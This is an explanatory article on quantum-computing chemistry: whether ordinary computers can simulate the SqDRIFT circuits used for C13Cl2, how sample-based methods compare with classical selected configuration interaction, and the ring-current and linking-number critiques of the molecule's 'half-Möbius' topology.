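The circuits used for C13Cl2 are short enough for an ordinary computer to simulate. Each excitation at most doubles the number of determinants, so a circuit with k excitations reaches at most 2<sup>k</sup> of them, however many qubits it uses.

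To simulate such a circuit, a program needs only a list of determinants and their amplitudes. The list begins with the starting determinant, whose amplitude is 1. For each excitation, the program goes through the list and finds the partner of each determinant on which the excitation can act. If the two amplitudes are a and b and the excitation acts for a time τ, they become

$$a' = a\cos\tau - i\,b\sin\tau, \qquad b' = b\cos\tau - i\,a\sin\tau$$

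apart from signs that account for the exchange of electrons. Terms that move no electrons change only the phases. After the last excitation, the squared magnitudes of the amplitudes give the probability of measuring each determinant.

| Excitations | Most determinants one circuit can reach | Where the team used circuits of this length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | C13Cl2 and coronene, on quantum processors |
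| 10 | 1,024 | C13Cl2, naphthalene and coronene, on quantum processors |
| 15 | 32,768 | C13Cl2, naphthalene and coronene, on quantum processors |
| 25 | 34 million | Naphthalene and coronene, on quantum processors |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | Naphthalene, in simulations only |

Simulating all 4,500 circuits for the neutral molecule would take at most about 50 million updates to the list, which a laptop could do in minutes. The circuits behind the published Dyson orbital had only five excitations each, so a program would need to track at most 32 determinants at a time. Piccinelli and colleagues observe that circuits with five excitations sample almost evenly from a limited set of determinants, but they do not state the 2<sup>k</sup> limit.

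This estimate leaves out noise, but a classical program can also add random errors. A useful test would be to replace the measured strings with simulated ones and repeat the rest of the calculation. If the energies and the Dyson orbital stayed the same, a laptop could have done the quantum processor's part of the work. Neither paper on C13Cl2 reports this test.

The simple method fails for longer circuits unless the molecule has few determinants in total, as naphthalene does. With 50 excitations, the limit exceeds 10<sup>15</sup> determinants, too many to list. Piccinelli and colleagues argue that ordinary computers could not easily reproduce a quantum advantage if one appeared, because generic quantum circuits are hard to sample from classically. That argument may apply to long SqDRIFT circuits. But a circuit with 20 excitations can reach only about a million determinants, and noise already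 dominated the results at that length in their tests on coronene, so current processors work best on the circuits that are easiest to simulate.

### The debate over sampling methods

SqDRIFT belongs to a family of methods that use a quantum processor only to select determinants. *Molecular Quantum Computations on a Protein* (2025) explains the idea behind them, which is that a suitable circuit can in principle produce a much more compact set of determinants than a classical rule can, while still allowing an accurate energy.

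The best-known member of the family is sample-based quantum diagonalization (SQD). It usually samples from a local unitary cluster Jastrow (LUCJ) circuit, which is meant to prepare a state resembling the ground state and whose settings come from a classical coupled-cluster calculation. In its most prominent demonstration, a team from IBM and the Japanese institute RIKEN used up to 77 qubits and the supercomputer Fugaku to study iron–sulfur clusters.

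Bonilla Vargas concludes that such methods have not beaten classical selected configuration interaction in any reproducible comparison on molecules with the same active space. Much of the evidence comes from a 2025 paper by Reinholdt and colleagues. Even with an assumed perfect, noise-free sampler, they obtained wave functions about ten times less compact than those from HCI on the systems SQD's developers had used to demonstrate the method. They also emphasized that samples from a ground state keep repeating the dominant determinants.

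Piccinelli and colleagues respond that SqDRIFT avoids this repetition because its circuits do not imitate the ground state, and their simulations of naphthalene support this claim. But their response doesn't show that SqDRIFT's determinants are better than those HCI would choose, and on C13Cl2 they were worse.

Gaberle and Jattana found a more general limit. In models of strongly interacting electrons on a lattice, the number of determinants needed grows exponentially with system size, even with an ideal sampler. This limits HCI as much as SQD, because any method based on a list of determinants fails when the wave function is spread over too many of them.

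Researchers have also asked how much of SQD's accuracy comes from the quantum processor. Bonilla Vargas reports that in 2026 Vaquero-Sabater and colleagues fed random determinants into the configuration recovery loop and got the same accuracy, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from the classical repair step. Piccinelli and colleagues saw something similar in naphthalene. An LUCJ circuit barely improved on the Hartree–Fock energy in noise-free simulation but did better on a noisy processor, because the errors, once repaired, supplied determinants that the circuit itself had not.

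This finding is a reason for caution about the 100-qubit results for C13Cl2, which used configuration recovery. It does not apply directly to the *Science* paper, where the team discarded faulty strings instead of repairing them. Repeating the follow-up calculation with random strings in place of the measured ones would show how much the quantum samples contributed.

Also in 2026, Belagali and colleagues proved that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate LUCJ circuits with a single layer. They repeated the 77-qubit experiment on a laptop and obtained a lower energy. They calculated this energy without reproducing the individual samples the processor had returned. The proof does not cover SqDRIFT, which uses different circuits, but the short circuits used for C13Cl2 are easy to simulate anyway because they reach so few determinants.

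*Observation of Improved Accuracy over Classical Sparse Ground-State Solvers* (2026), by William Kirby and colleagues, however, reports that a quantum computer found ground states more accurately than classical solvers designed for sparse wave functions. Piccinelli and colleagues cite this result but still call it an open question whether quantum selection beats classical selection in general. Bonilla Vargas mentions a contested claim of quantum advantage with 49 qubits, apparently from the same experiment, but excludes it from the negative verdict on molecules.

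Better circuits might also help. In simulations of the nitrogen molecule with up to 32 qubits, another group trained a neural network to design circuits based on the energy their samples gave. When the electrons were strongly correlated, the resulting subspaces were about half the size of those from HCI. Few other results show circuit sampling producing a smaller subspace than HCI. Because the simulations were classical, this result supports the potential of such circuits more than the need for quantum hardware.

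### Later calculations on molecules

Researchers have continued to apply these methods to larger systems. Bonilla Vargas cites calculations on two complexes of a protein and a small molecule, with 11,608 and 12,635 atoms. These calculations divide each complex into fragments, so the number of atoms is a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem the quantum processor handles.

SqDRIFT is also used in other methods. One of them, Q-WAVE, combines determinants sampled on IBM's Heron processors with a classically generated list and trains a neural network to propose more. It gave accurate energies using 52 qubits for ethylene and 60 for a molecule of two chromium atoms, which is notoriously difficult to model, although the chromium result needed a final classical correction. Bonilla Vargas points out that nobody has tested how well Q-WAVE would do with the classical list alone. The extended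 calculations on C13Cl2 have not been tested without the quantum samples either.

The most recent comparison between SqDRIFT and classical methods is in the October 2026 version of the paper by Piccinelli and colleagues. They studied coronene again, using ibm_boston, a processor of the same revision as ibm_pittsburgh. Before each job, they measured the readout error of every qubit and chose a chain of good qubits. They replaced any drawn excitation that would have no effect, and they used configuration recovery with the important determinants carried over.

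The best estimate of coronene's exact energy comes from full configuration interaction quantum Monte Carlo (FCIQMC), in which up to a billion random walkers explore the determinants. Despite the name, this method runs on ordinary computers. The other energies compare with it as follows:

| Method | Energy above the best estimate (eV) |
|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | 7.48 |
| CISD | 1.71 |
| SqDRIFT, on the older processor ibm_aachen | 1.58 |
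| CCSD | 0.22 |
| Extended SqDRIFT, on ibm_boston | About 0.2 |
| HCI, largest calculation | 0.08 |
| CCSD(T) | 0.05 |

CISD includes every determinant that differs from the starting one by at most two electrons, which is 29,737 for coronene. On ibm_boston, SqDRIFT reached a lower energy than CISD with fewer determinants. As the lists of determinants grew, SqDRIFT kept pace with HCI at first, then levelled off while HCI continued to improve. This is a better result than the one for C13Cl2, and the best evidence so far that the processor's samples can lead to a good choice of determinants.

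The comparison is somewhat biased in SqDRIFT's favor, however, because its shorter lists depend on a much larger classical calculation. Piccinelli and colleagues first solved the problem with all the sampled determinants, then ranked them by weight and kept the most important for each list. SqDRIFT again needed the extension step to get close to the best classical energies, and that step brought it level with CCSD. CCSD(T) did better than both SqDRIFT and HCI without selecting determinants.

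Coupled-cluster methods such as CCSD and CCSD(T) do well on coronene because its electrons are not strongly correlated. Piccinelli and colleagues write that these methods are the better choice when one determinant dominates the ground state. They expect selection to be most useful when several determinants have similar weights but the number of determinants that matter is still manageable.

By that standard, the flat singlet of C13Cl2 would have been a better test than the twisted singlet, which is dominated by a single determinant. In the team's conventional calculation, the flat singlet is an almost equal mixture of two configurations, a description that Wang and colleagues dispute. An accurate calculation with a larger active space could help settle the disagreement and improve the estimate of how much twisting lowers the ring's energy.

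## Independent calculations that question the half-Möbius description

The most detailed published challenge to the half-Möbius description appeared in *Chemical Science* on 27 June 2026. Wang and colleagues, seven theoretical chemists at the universities of Helsinki, Linköping and Mainz, calculated the currents that a magnetic field would induce in C13Cl2 and concluded that chemists can explain the molecule without a new kind of topology. Dage Sundholm of Helsinki, who suggested the topic, and Jürgen Gauss of Mainz had helped develop the method. Sundholm and two other members of the group had also studied aromaticity in odd-numbered carbon rings.

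Henry Rzepa had raised a different objection on 13 March, eight days after the *Science* paper came out, asking whether the quarter-turn accounts for all of the twist.

### Calculating a ring current

Wang and colleagues used the gauge-including magnetically induced currents (GIMIC) method to calculate the currents induced by a magnetic field perpendicular to the ring. GIMIC starts from a conventional calculation of the molecule's electrons and their response to a weak magnetic field. Its basis functions include the field, so the results don't depend on where the origin of the coordinates lies. The method gives the current density **J** at every point on a grid, per tesla of applied field.

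To find the ring current, one takes a plane that runs outwards from the centre of the ring through one carbon–carbon bond, and adds up the current that crosses it:

$$I=\iint \mathbf J\cdot d\mathbf S$$

A positive (diatropic) current marks an aromatic ring and a negative (paratropic) current an antiaromatic one. Benzene's current is about 12 nanoamperes per tesla (nA/T). Charge cannot build up anywhere in the ring, so the net current must be the same through every bond. The net current in twisted C13Cl2 was about −6.2 nA/T at each bond.

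Ampère's law gives an independent check, because a current can also be worked out from the magnetic field around it. With σ for the magnetic shielding along an axis y through the centre of the ring,

$$I=\frac{1}{\mu_0}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\sigma_{yy}(y)\,dy$$

where μ<sub>0</sub> is the magnetic constant. This gave −6.24 nA/T for the twisted molecule, against −6.19 from adding up the current directly.

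### An aromatic flat ring and a weakly antiaromatic twisted one

Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation with several methods, using the same two DFT shapes:

| Method | Twisted singlet (nA/T) | Flat singlet (nA/T) |
|---|---|---|
| Hartree–Fock | −4.63 | 29.5 |
| DFT (ωB97X) | −6.24 | 31.5 |
| CCSD | −5.67 | 31.6 |
| CASSCF (12,12) | −3.68 | 7.22 |
| CASSCF (16,16) | −3.77 | – |

By these figures, the flat singlet is strongly aromatic and the twisted singlet is weakly antiaromatic. The bond lengths are consistent with this, since aromatic rings tend to have more equal bonds. Along the seven-bond stretch, bond lengths alternate between about 1.23 and 1.33 Å in the flat ring and between about 1.21 and 1.37 Å in the twisted ring. Chemistry World states the opposite, that the molecule becomes more aromatic as it loses symmetry.

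In the flat ring, the current flows smoothly around the molecule, and the out-of-plane π orbitals contribute 21.7 of the 31.5 nA/T. In the twisted ring, the paratropic current winds in vertical loops around the six-bond stretch and passes along the inner side of the seven-bond stretch. The total is small because three helical orbitals contribute −12.7 nA/T and the out-of-plane π orbitals −5.6 nA/T, but the remaining orbitals mostly cancel this with +12.1 nA/T.

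Wang and colleagues explain both results with Hückel's ordinary counting rule. In the flat ring, three occupied frontier orbitals, separated in energy from the rest, hold six electrons (4n + 2). In the twisted ring, the two highest occupied orbitals hold four electrons (4n) and have strong paratropic currents. This explanation is weak because they chose which orbitals to count after calculating the currents, and both shapes have 24 π electrons. They acknowledge that the count is difficult for this molecule. For the flat ring, the division into 14 out-of-plane and 10 in-plane electrons is a simpler reason to expect aromaticity.

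### Comparing the two sets of aromaticity values

Rončević and colleagues calculated the magnetic shift (NICS) at a point 2 Å from the ring's centre, and its sign convention is the opposite of the one for currents. A rough conversion is possible if the current is treated as a thin circular loop of radius R:

$$\text{NICS}\approx-\frac{\mu_0 I R^2}{2\,(R^2+z^2)^{3/2}}$$

With R = 2.7 Å and z = 2 Å, each nA/T of diatropic current gives about −1.2 parts per million (ppm). The table converts Wang's currents to the NICS scale using this estimate, which neither group made.

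| State and shape | NICS reported by Rončević and colleagues (ppm) | NICS estimated from the currents of Wang and colleagues (ppm) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat triplet | 6.2 | Not calculated |
| Flat singlet, mostly with two half-filled orbitals, in the triplet's shape | 3.3 | Not calculated |
| Flat singlet with all electrons paired | −26.9 (early calculation) | −38 with DFT, −9 with CASSCF |
| Twisted singlet, isolated | −3.7 | +7.5 with DFT, +4.4 with CASSCF |

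The two values that seem to conflict most, 3.3 ppm and the flat singlet's −38 ppm, belong to different electronic states in different shapes. Both groups found that the ring is aromatic in the flat singlet with paired electrons. They disagree about which of the two states is lower in energy.

That question is still open. Wang and colleagues find that the paired state is lowest in energy, but they use an (8,8) active space, which is smaller than the team's. Their calculated current for the flat ring also depends strongly on the method, falling from 31.6 nA/T with CCSD to 7.22 nA/T with CASSCF. They trust CCSD more because CASSCF misses much of the dynamic correlation, but CCSD starts from a single determinant, which would be a poor starting point if the team is right about the state. The energy needed to reach the lowest triplet is also uncertain. For the flat shape, it is 0.67 electronvolts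 with one coupled-cluster method and about 1.8 with another.

The results for the twisted singlet are more directly comparable. Both groups studied an isolated molecule in the same state and used CASSCF with a (12,12) active space, yet one found weak aromaticity and the other weak antiaromaticity. They used different molecular shapes, but DFT still gave −6.50 nA/T when Wang and colleagues switched to a shape optimized with CASPT2. A shift at one point also responds to local eddies that a net ring current leaves out. The disagreement is real but small, and the team itself found weak antiaromaticity for the molecule's shape on salt. Calculating the shift and the ring current with the same method and coordinates would show where the difference comes from.

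### Linking number, twist and writhe

The rest of the dispute concerns how to count turns. When a strip of paper is joined end to end to make a ring, its linking number Lk here counts the half-turns made before joining. Lk is 0 for an untwisted strip, 1 for a half-turn (a Möbius strip) and 2 for a full turn. Because each unit is a half-turn, chemists often write Lk as a multiple of π. Bending the strip does not change Lk, but cutting it or passing it through itself can.

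A strip can also coil. Wind one flat around a pencil for a single turn, slide the pencil out and pull the ends apart without letting them rotate. The coil disappears and a full twist takes its place. Coiling, or writhe (Wr), can turn into twist (Tw) in this way, but their sum for a closed strip is fixed:

$$Lk = Tw + Wr$$

This is the Călugăreanu–White–Fuller theorem. Twist and writhe can each take any value, while Lk for a paper strip is a whole number. In units of half-turns,

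$$Tw=\frac1\pi\oint \mathbf t\cdot\Big(\mathbf u\times\frac{d\mathbf u}{ds}\Big)ds, \qquad Wr=\frac{1}{2\pi}\oint\!\!\oint\frac{(\mathbf r_1-\mathbf r_2)\cdot(d\mathbf r_1\times d\mathbf r_2)}{|\mathbf r_1-\mathbf r_2|^3}$$

where **t** points along the strip's central line, **u** points from that line to one edge, s is the distance along the line, and **r**<sub>1</sub> and **r**<sub>2</sub> are two points on it. The twist depends on how the edge turns around the central line. The writhe depends only on the central line itself, and is zero if that line lies in a plane and does not cross itself.

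### Has some of the twist been missed?

In *The first “half-Möbius” molecule*, Rzepa describes making a similar mistake with C14H14, a figure-eight ring. He added up the rotation of its p orbitals and got about 180° in one circuit. But the orbitals returned to their starting orientation after that circuit, which requires 360°. The ring's coiling, or writhe, accounted for the rest, with Tw = 1.11 and Wr = 0.89 adding up to Lk = 2. If C13Cl2 had a writhe of about 0.5 as well as its quarter-turn of twist, it would have Lk = 1 and be an ordinary Möbius molecule.

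Rzepa did not report a writhe for C13Cl2. His two recalculated shapes do not settle the question, because one is flat and so has no writhe, while the other is buckled.

In the later paper, Wang and colleagues constructed a ribbon from the carbon backbone and the lobes of the highest occupied molecular orbital (HOMO), and found that its writhe was 0.06. Writhe depends only on the central line, so this should be close to the writhe of the carbon ring. It corresponds to about 11°, far short of the 90° that Rzepa's suggestion needs, so the suggestion is probably wrong. The DFT shape is probably also more twisted than the real one, because a closely related DFT method gave a twist of 37° where CASPT2 gave 24°. The team has published its CASPT2 coordinates, so anyone could check the writhe directly.

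### Can a linking number be one half?

Wang and colleagues argue that the theorem rules out half-Möbius topology because the linking number, Lk, must be a whole number. That holds for a paper strip, whose ends match every 180° of twist, but the ends of a square bar match every 90°. Wang and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody has extended the theorem to ribbons with four edges.

A simple extension is possible. Follow one face of the bar around the ring, and suppose that it comes back k quarter-turns from where it started. Twisting the bar evenly by k quarter-turns in the opposite direction would make the face meet itself, and the linking number would then be an even number, 2j. Undoing that extra twist adds back k/2 half-turns, so the original bar has

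$$Tw+Wr = 2j+\frac{k}{2}$$

With j = 0 and k = 1, the sum is ½, so the theorem allows a quarter-turn but is not evidence for one.

Wang and colleagues also suggest a test in which a paper strip is wrapped four times around a cylinder, to copy the four circuits of a half-Möbius ring, and its ends are joined after a 360° twist. They find |Lk| = 4 or 8, depending on the directions of wrapping and twisting, and conclude that the ordinary theorem describes the result. The two values are 6 − 2 and 6 + 2. The 6 comes from closing the four-lap strip, which has to cross its other laps three times, with each crossing counting for 2. An untwisted strip would also have this 6. The twist contributes the other 2, which corresponds to 360° over four laps, the same 90° per lap that was put into the strip.

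### Why an orbital and its basis give different counts

Wang and colleagues report a linking number of 6 for the HOMO, whose lobes make three full turns around the carbon ring in a single circuit. They note that the paper strip also gives 6 if one leaves out its twist, but this agreement looks accidental because the strip's 6 comes from wrapping it for four laps.

An orbital can make three turns in a basis that makes a quarter of one. In the idealized ring of thirteen identical atoms, consider an orbital whose lobe keeps the same size and turns steadily relative to the basis, by q full turns per circuit. If the basis itself makes b turns, the lobe makes

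$$n = q + b$$

turns in space. The orbital has only one value at each point, so n must be a whole number. For 24 electrons, the highest occupied orbitals are then as follows:

| Ring | Turns of the basis, b | Highest occupied q | Turns of the lobe, n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hückel | 0 | 3 or −3 | 3 or −3 |
| Half-Möbius | ¼ | 11/4 | 3 |
| Möbius | ½ | 5/2 or −5/2 | 3 or −2 |

A half-Möbius ring should have three turns, or Lk = 6, but three turns are also possible in the other two. The count depends mainly on the number of electrons in the ring, so it cannot show which basis is right.

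In the real molecule, the count also depends on small details of the HOMO, which winds clearly only along the six-bond stretch. Elsewhere it lies mostly above and below the ring, and where its sign changes, a small in-plane component determines whether the lobe turns clockwise or anticlockwise from up to down.

The linking numbers of the currents are even less informative, because the current in C13Cl2 has no single linking number to compare with the orbital's. Wang and colleagues traced many paths through the calculated current and treated neighbouring paths as the edges of a ribbon. In tests, this procedure gave a linking number (Lk) of 0 for benzene and 1 for the Möbius ring C9H9<sup>+</sup>. In C13Cl2, the strongest paths loop three times around the six-bond stretch and have Lk = 6, but others loop four or five times and have Lk = 8 or 10. The HOMO also has Lk = 6, but almost all of it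 is twist (5.94), while for the strongest current paths it is almost all writhe (5.76).

### Helical orbitals without a quarter-turn

The small writhe creates a problem for the half-Möbius description. Neighbouring p orbitals overlap most when they point the same way, so an electron that moves from atom to atom through this overlap keeps its orientation as nearly as the ring allows. Over one circuit it turns by only about 11°, the angle due to the writhe. The 90° turn in the half-Möbius description would have to come from other couplings. Rončević and colleagues suggest that mixing between σ and π orbitals is important, but they have not shown that it produces a 90° turn.

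A helical HOMO does not require one. When a coupling V mixes two orbitals whose energies differ by Δ, the mixing angle α satisfies

$$\tan 2\alpha = \frac{2V}{\Delta}$$

If Δ is close to zero, α is close to 45° and the orbitals mix almost equally, even if V is small. Flat C13Cl2 has an in-plane and an out-of-plane orbital of similar energy, so mild buckling could turn this pair into helical orbitals and leave most of the others nearly unchanged.

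The orbitals that Wang and colleagues calculated fit this picture. Only three occupied orbitals of the twisted molecule are helical, and most of the other valence orbitals still get more than half of their character from a single type, such as in-plane or out-of-plane π. The 50% threshold is loose, and the comparison depends on their version of the flat singlet, but the orbitals are still a better argument against the quarter-turn than any of the linking numbers.

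A calculation that does not depend on the choice of basis could test it further. Between each pair of neighbouring atoms, a 2 × 2 matrix T<sub>j</sub> describes how the two p orbitals on one couple to the two on the next. Multiplying these matrices around the ring gives

$$W = T_{13}\cdots T_2\,T_1$$

Rotating the basis on any atom changes the individual matrices but not the eigenvalues of W. For ideal rings with couplings taken as positive, both eigenvalues are positive in a Hückel ring, negative in a Möbius ring, and i and −i times a positive number in a half-Möbius ring. The two carbons bonded to chlorine have only one p orbital each, so the calculation would need effective couplings across them. Neither group's paper includes this test.

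### What depends on the description

In their own calculations, Wang and colleagues also find the buckled shape, the two mirror-image forms and the helical electron density, using methods mostly different from the team's. These features do not depend on how one counts turns. The results therefore support the *Science* paper on the points that the microscope can test.

The quarter-turn comes from the choice of basis. The Berry phase of π/2 and the quarter-integer angular momentum follow from the quarter-turn, so all three would disappear in an untwisted basis. To show that the phase has a physical meaning, the team would need to identify an effect that an untwisted description cannot reproduce.

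Aromaticity is more complicated. A ring current is a physical quantity, and its value is the same in any complete description. Only the explanation of the value depends on topology. Rončević and colleagues attribute the weak aromaticity of the twisted singlet to a topology between Hückel and Möbius, but the idealized ring does not bear this out. Putting f flux quanta through a half-Möbius ring with 24 electrons changes every q to q + f, and adding up the energies of the electrons gives, for a weak field,

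$$E(f)=E(0)\cos\frac{2\pi f}{13}$$

E(0) is negative, so a field in either direction raises the energy, which indicates a diatropic current. The ideal half-Möbius ring is therefore aromatic, and an ideal Möbius ring with 24 electrons follows the same formula with almost the same E(0). The near-zero values for the real molecule probably come more from its unequal bonds and the weak links at its chlorines than from its topology.

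As of early December 2026, Rončević and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either critique. Piccinelli and colleagues repeated the half-Möbius description in their follow-up, which predates the *Chemical Science* paper. They also made a stronger claim than the *Science* abstract, writing that the quantum algorithm can "reliably predict" the molecule's non-trivial topology. The algorithm calculates a wave function, and chemists still have to infer a topology from it.

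### Earlier predictions

IBM (2026) said in its press release that, to the scientists' knowledge, nobody had "synthesized, observed, or even formally predicted" a molecule with this topology. The closest precedents came from Rzepa's group around 2000.

*Double aromaticity and anti-aromaticity in small carbon rings* (Martín-Santamaría and Rzepa, 2000) mainly covers rings such as C10 and C14, whose two π systems are both aromatic, and C12, whose two π systems are both antiaromatic. Rončević and colleagues cite it for C13H2, along with the smaller ring C11H2. The short side of both rings is the three-carbon unit found in allene.

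In *Möbius Aromatics arising from a C=C=C ring component*, Martín-Santamaría, Lavan and Rzepa also proposed replacing one flat double bond of an aromatic ring with a twisted C=C=C unit, which would give a chiral ring with 4n π electrons and Möbius aromaticity. The six-bond stretch of C13Cl2 is a longer chain of the same type.

In *Möbius and Hückel Molecular Orbitals arising from C=C=C components in Annulene rings*, Martín-Santamaría and Rzepa examined cycloheptatetraene, a seven-membered ring with one C=C=C unit. They found two occupied Hückel orbitals, two occupied Möbius orbitals and one that was harder to classify. They therefore assigned a topology to each orbital, whereas the half-Möbius description assigns one to the basis of the whole π system.

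None of these papers seems to propose a basis that makes a quarter-turn, so IBM's statement is defensible if that is what "such topology" means. Rzepa has not claimed to have predicted this topology, and in *The first “half-Möbius” molecule* he calls the concept "quite new and thought provoking".
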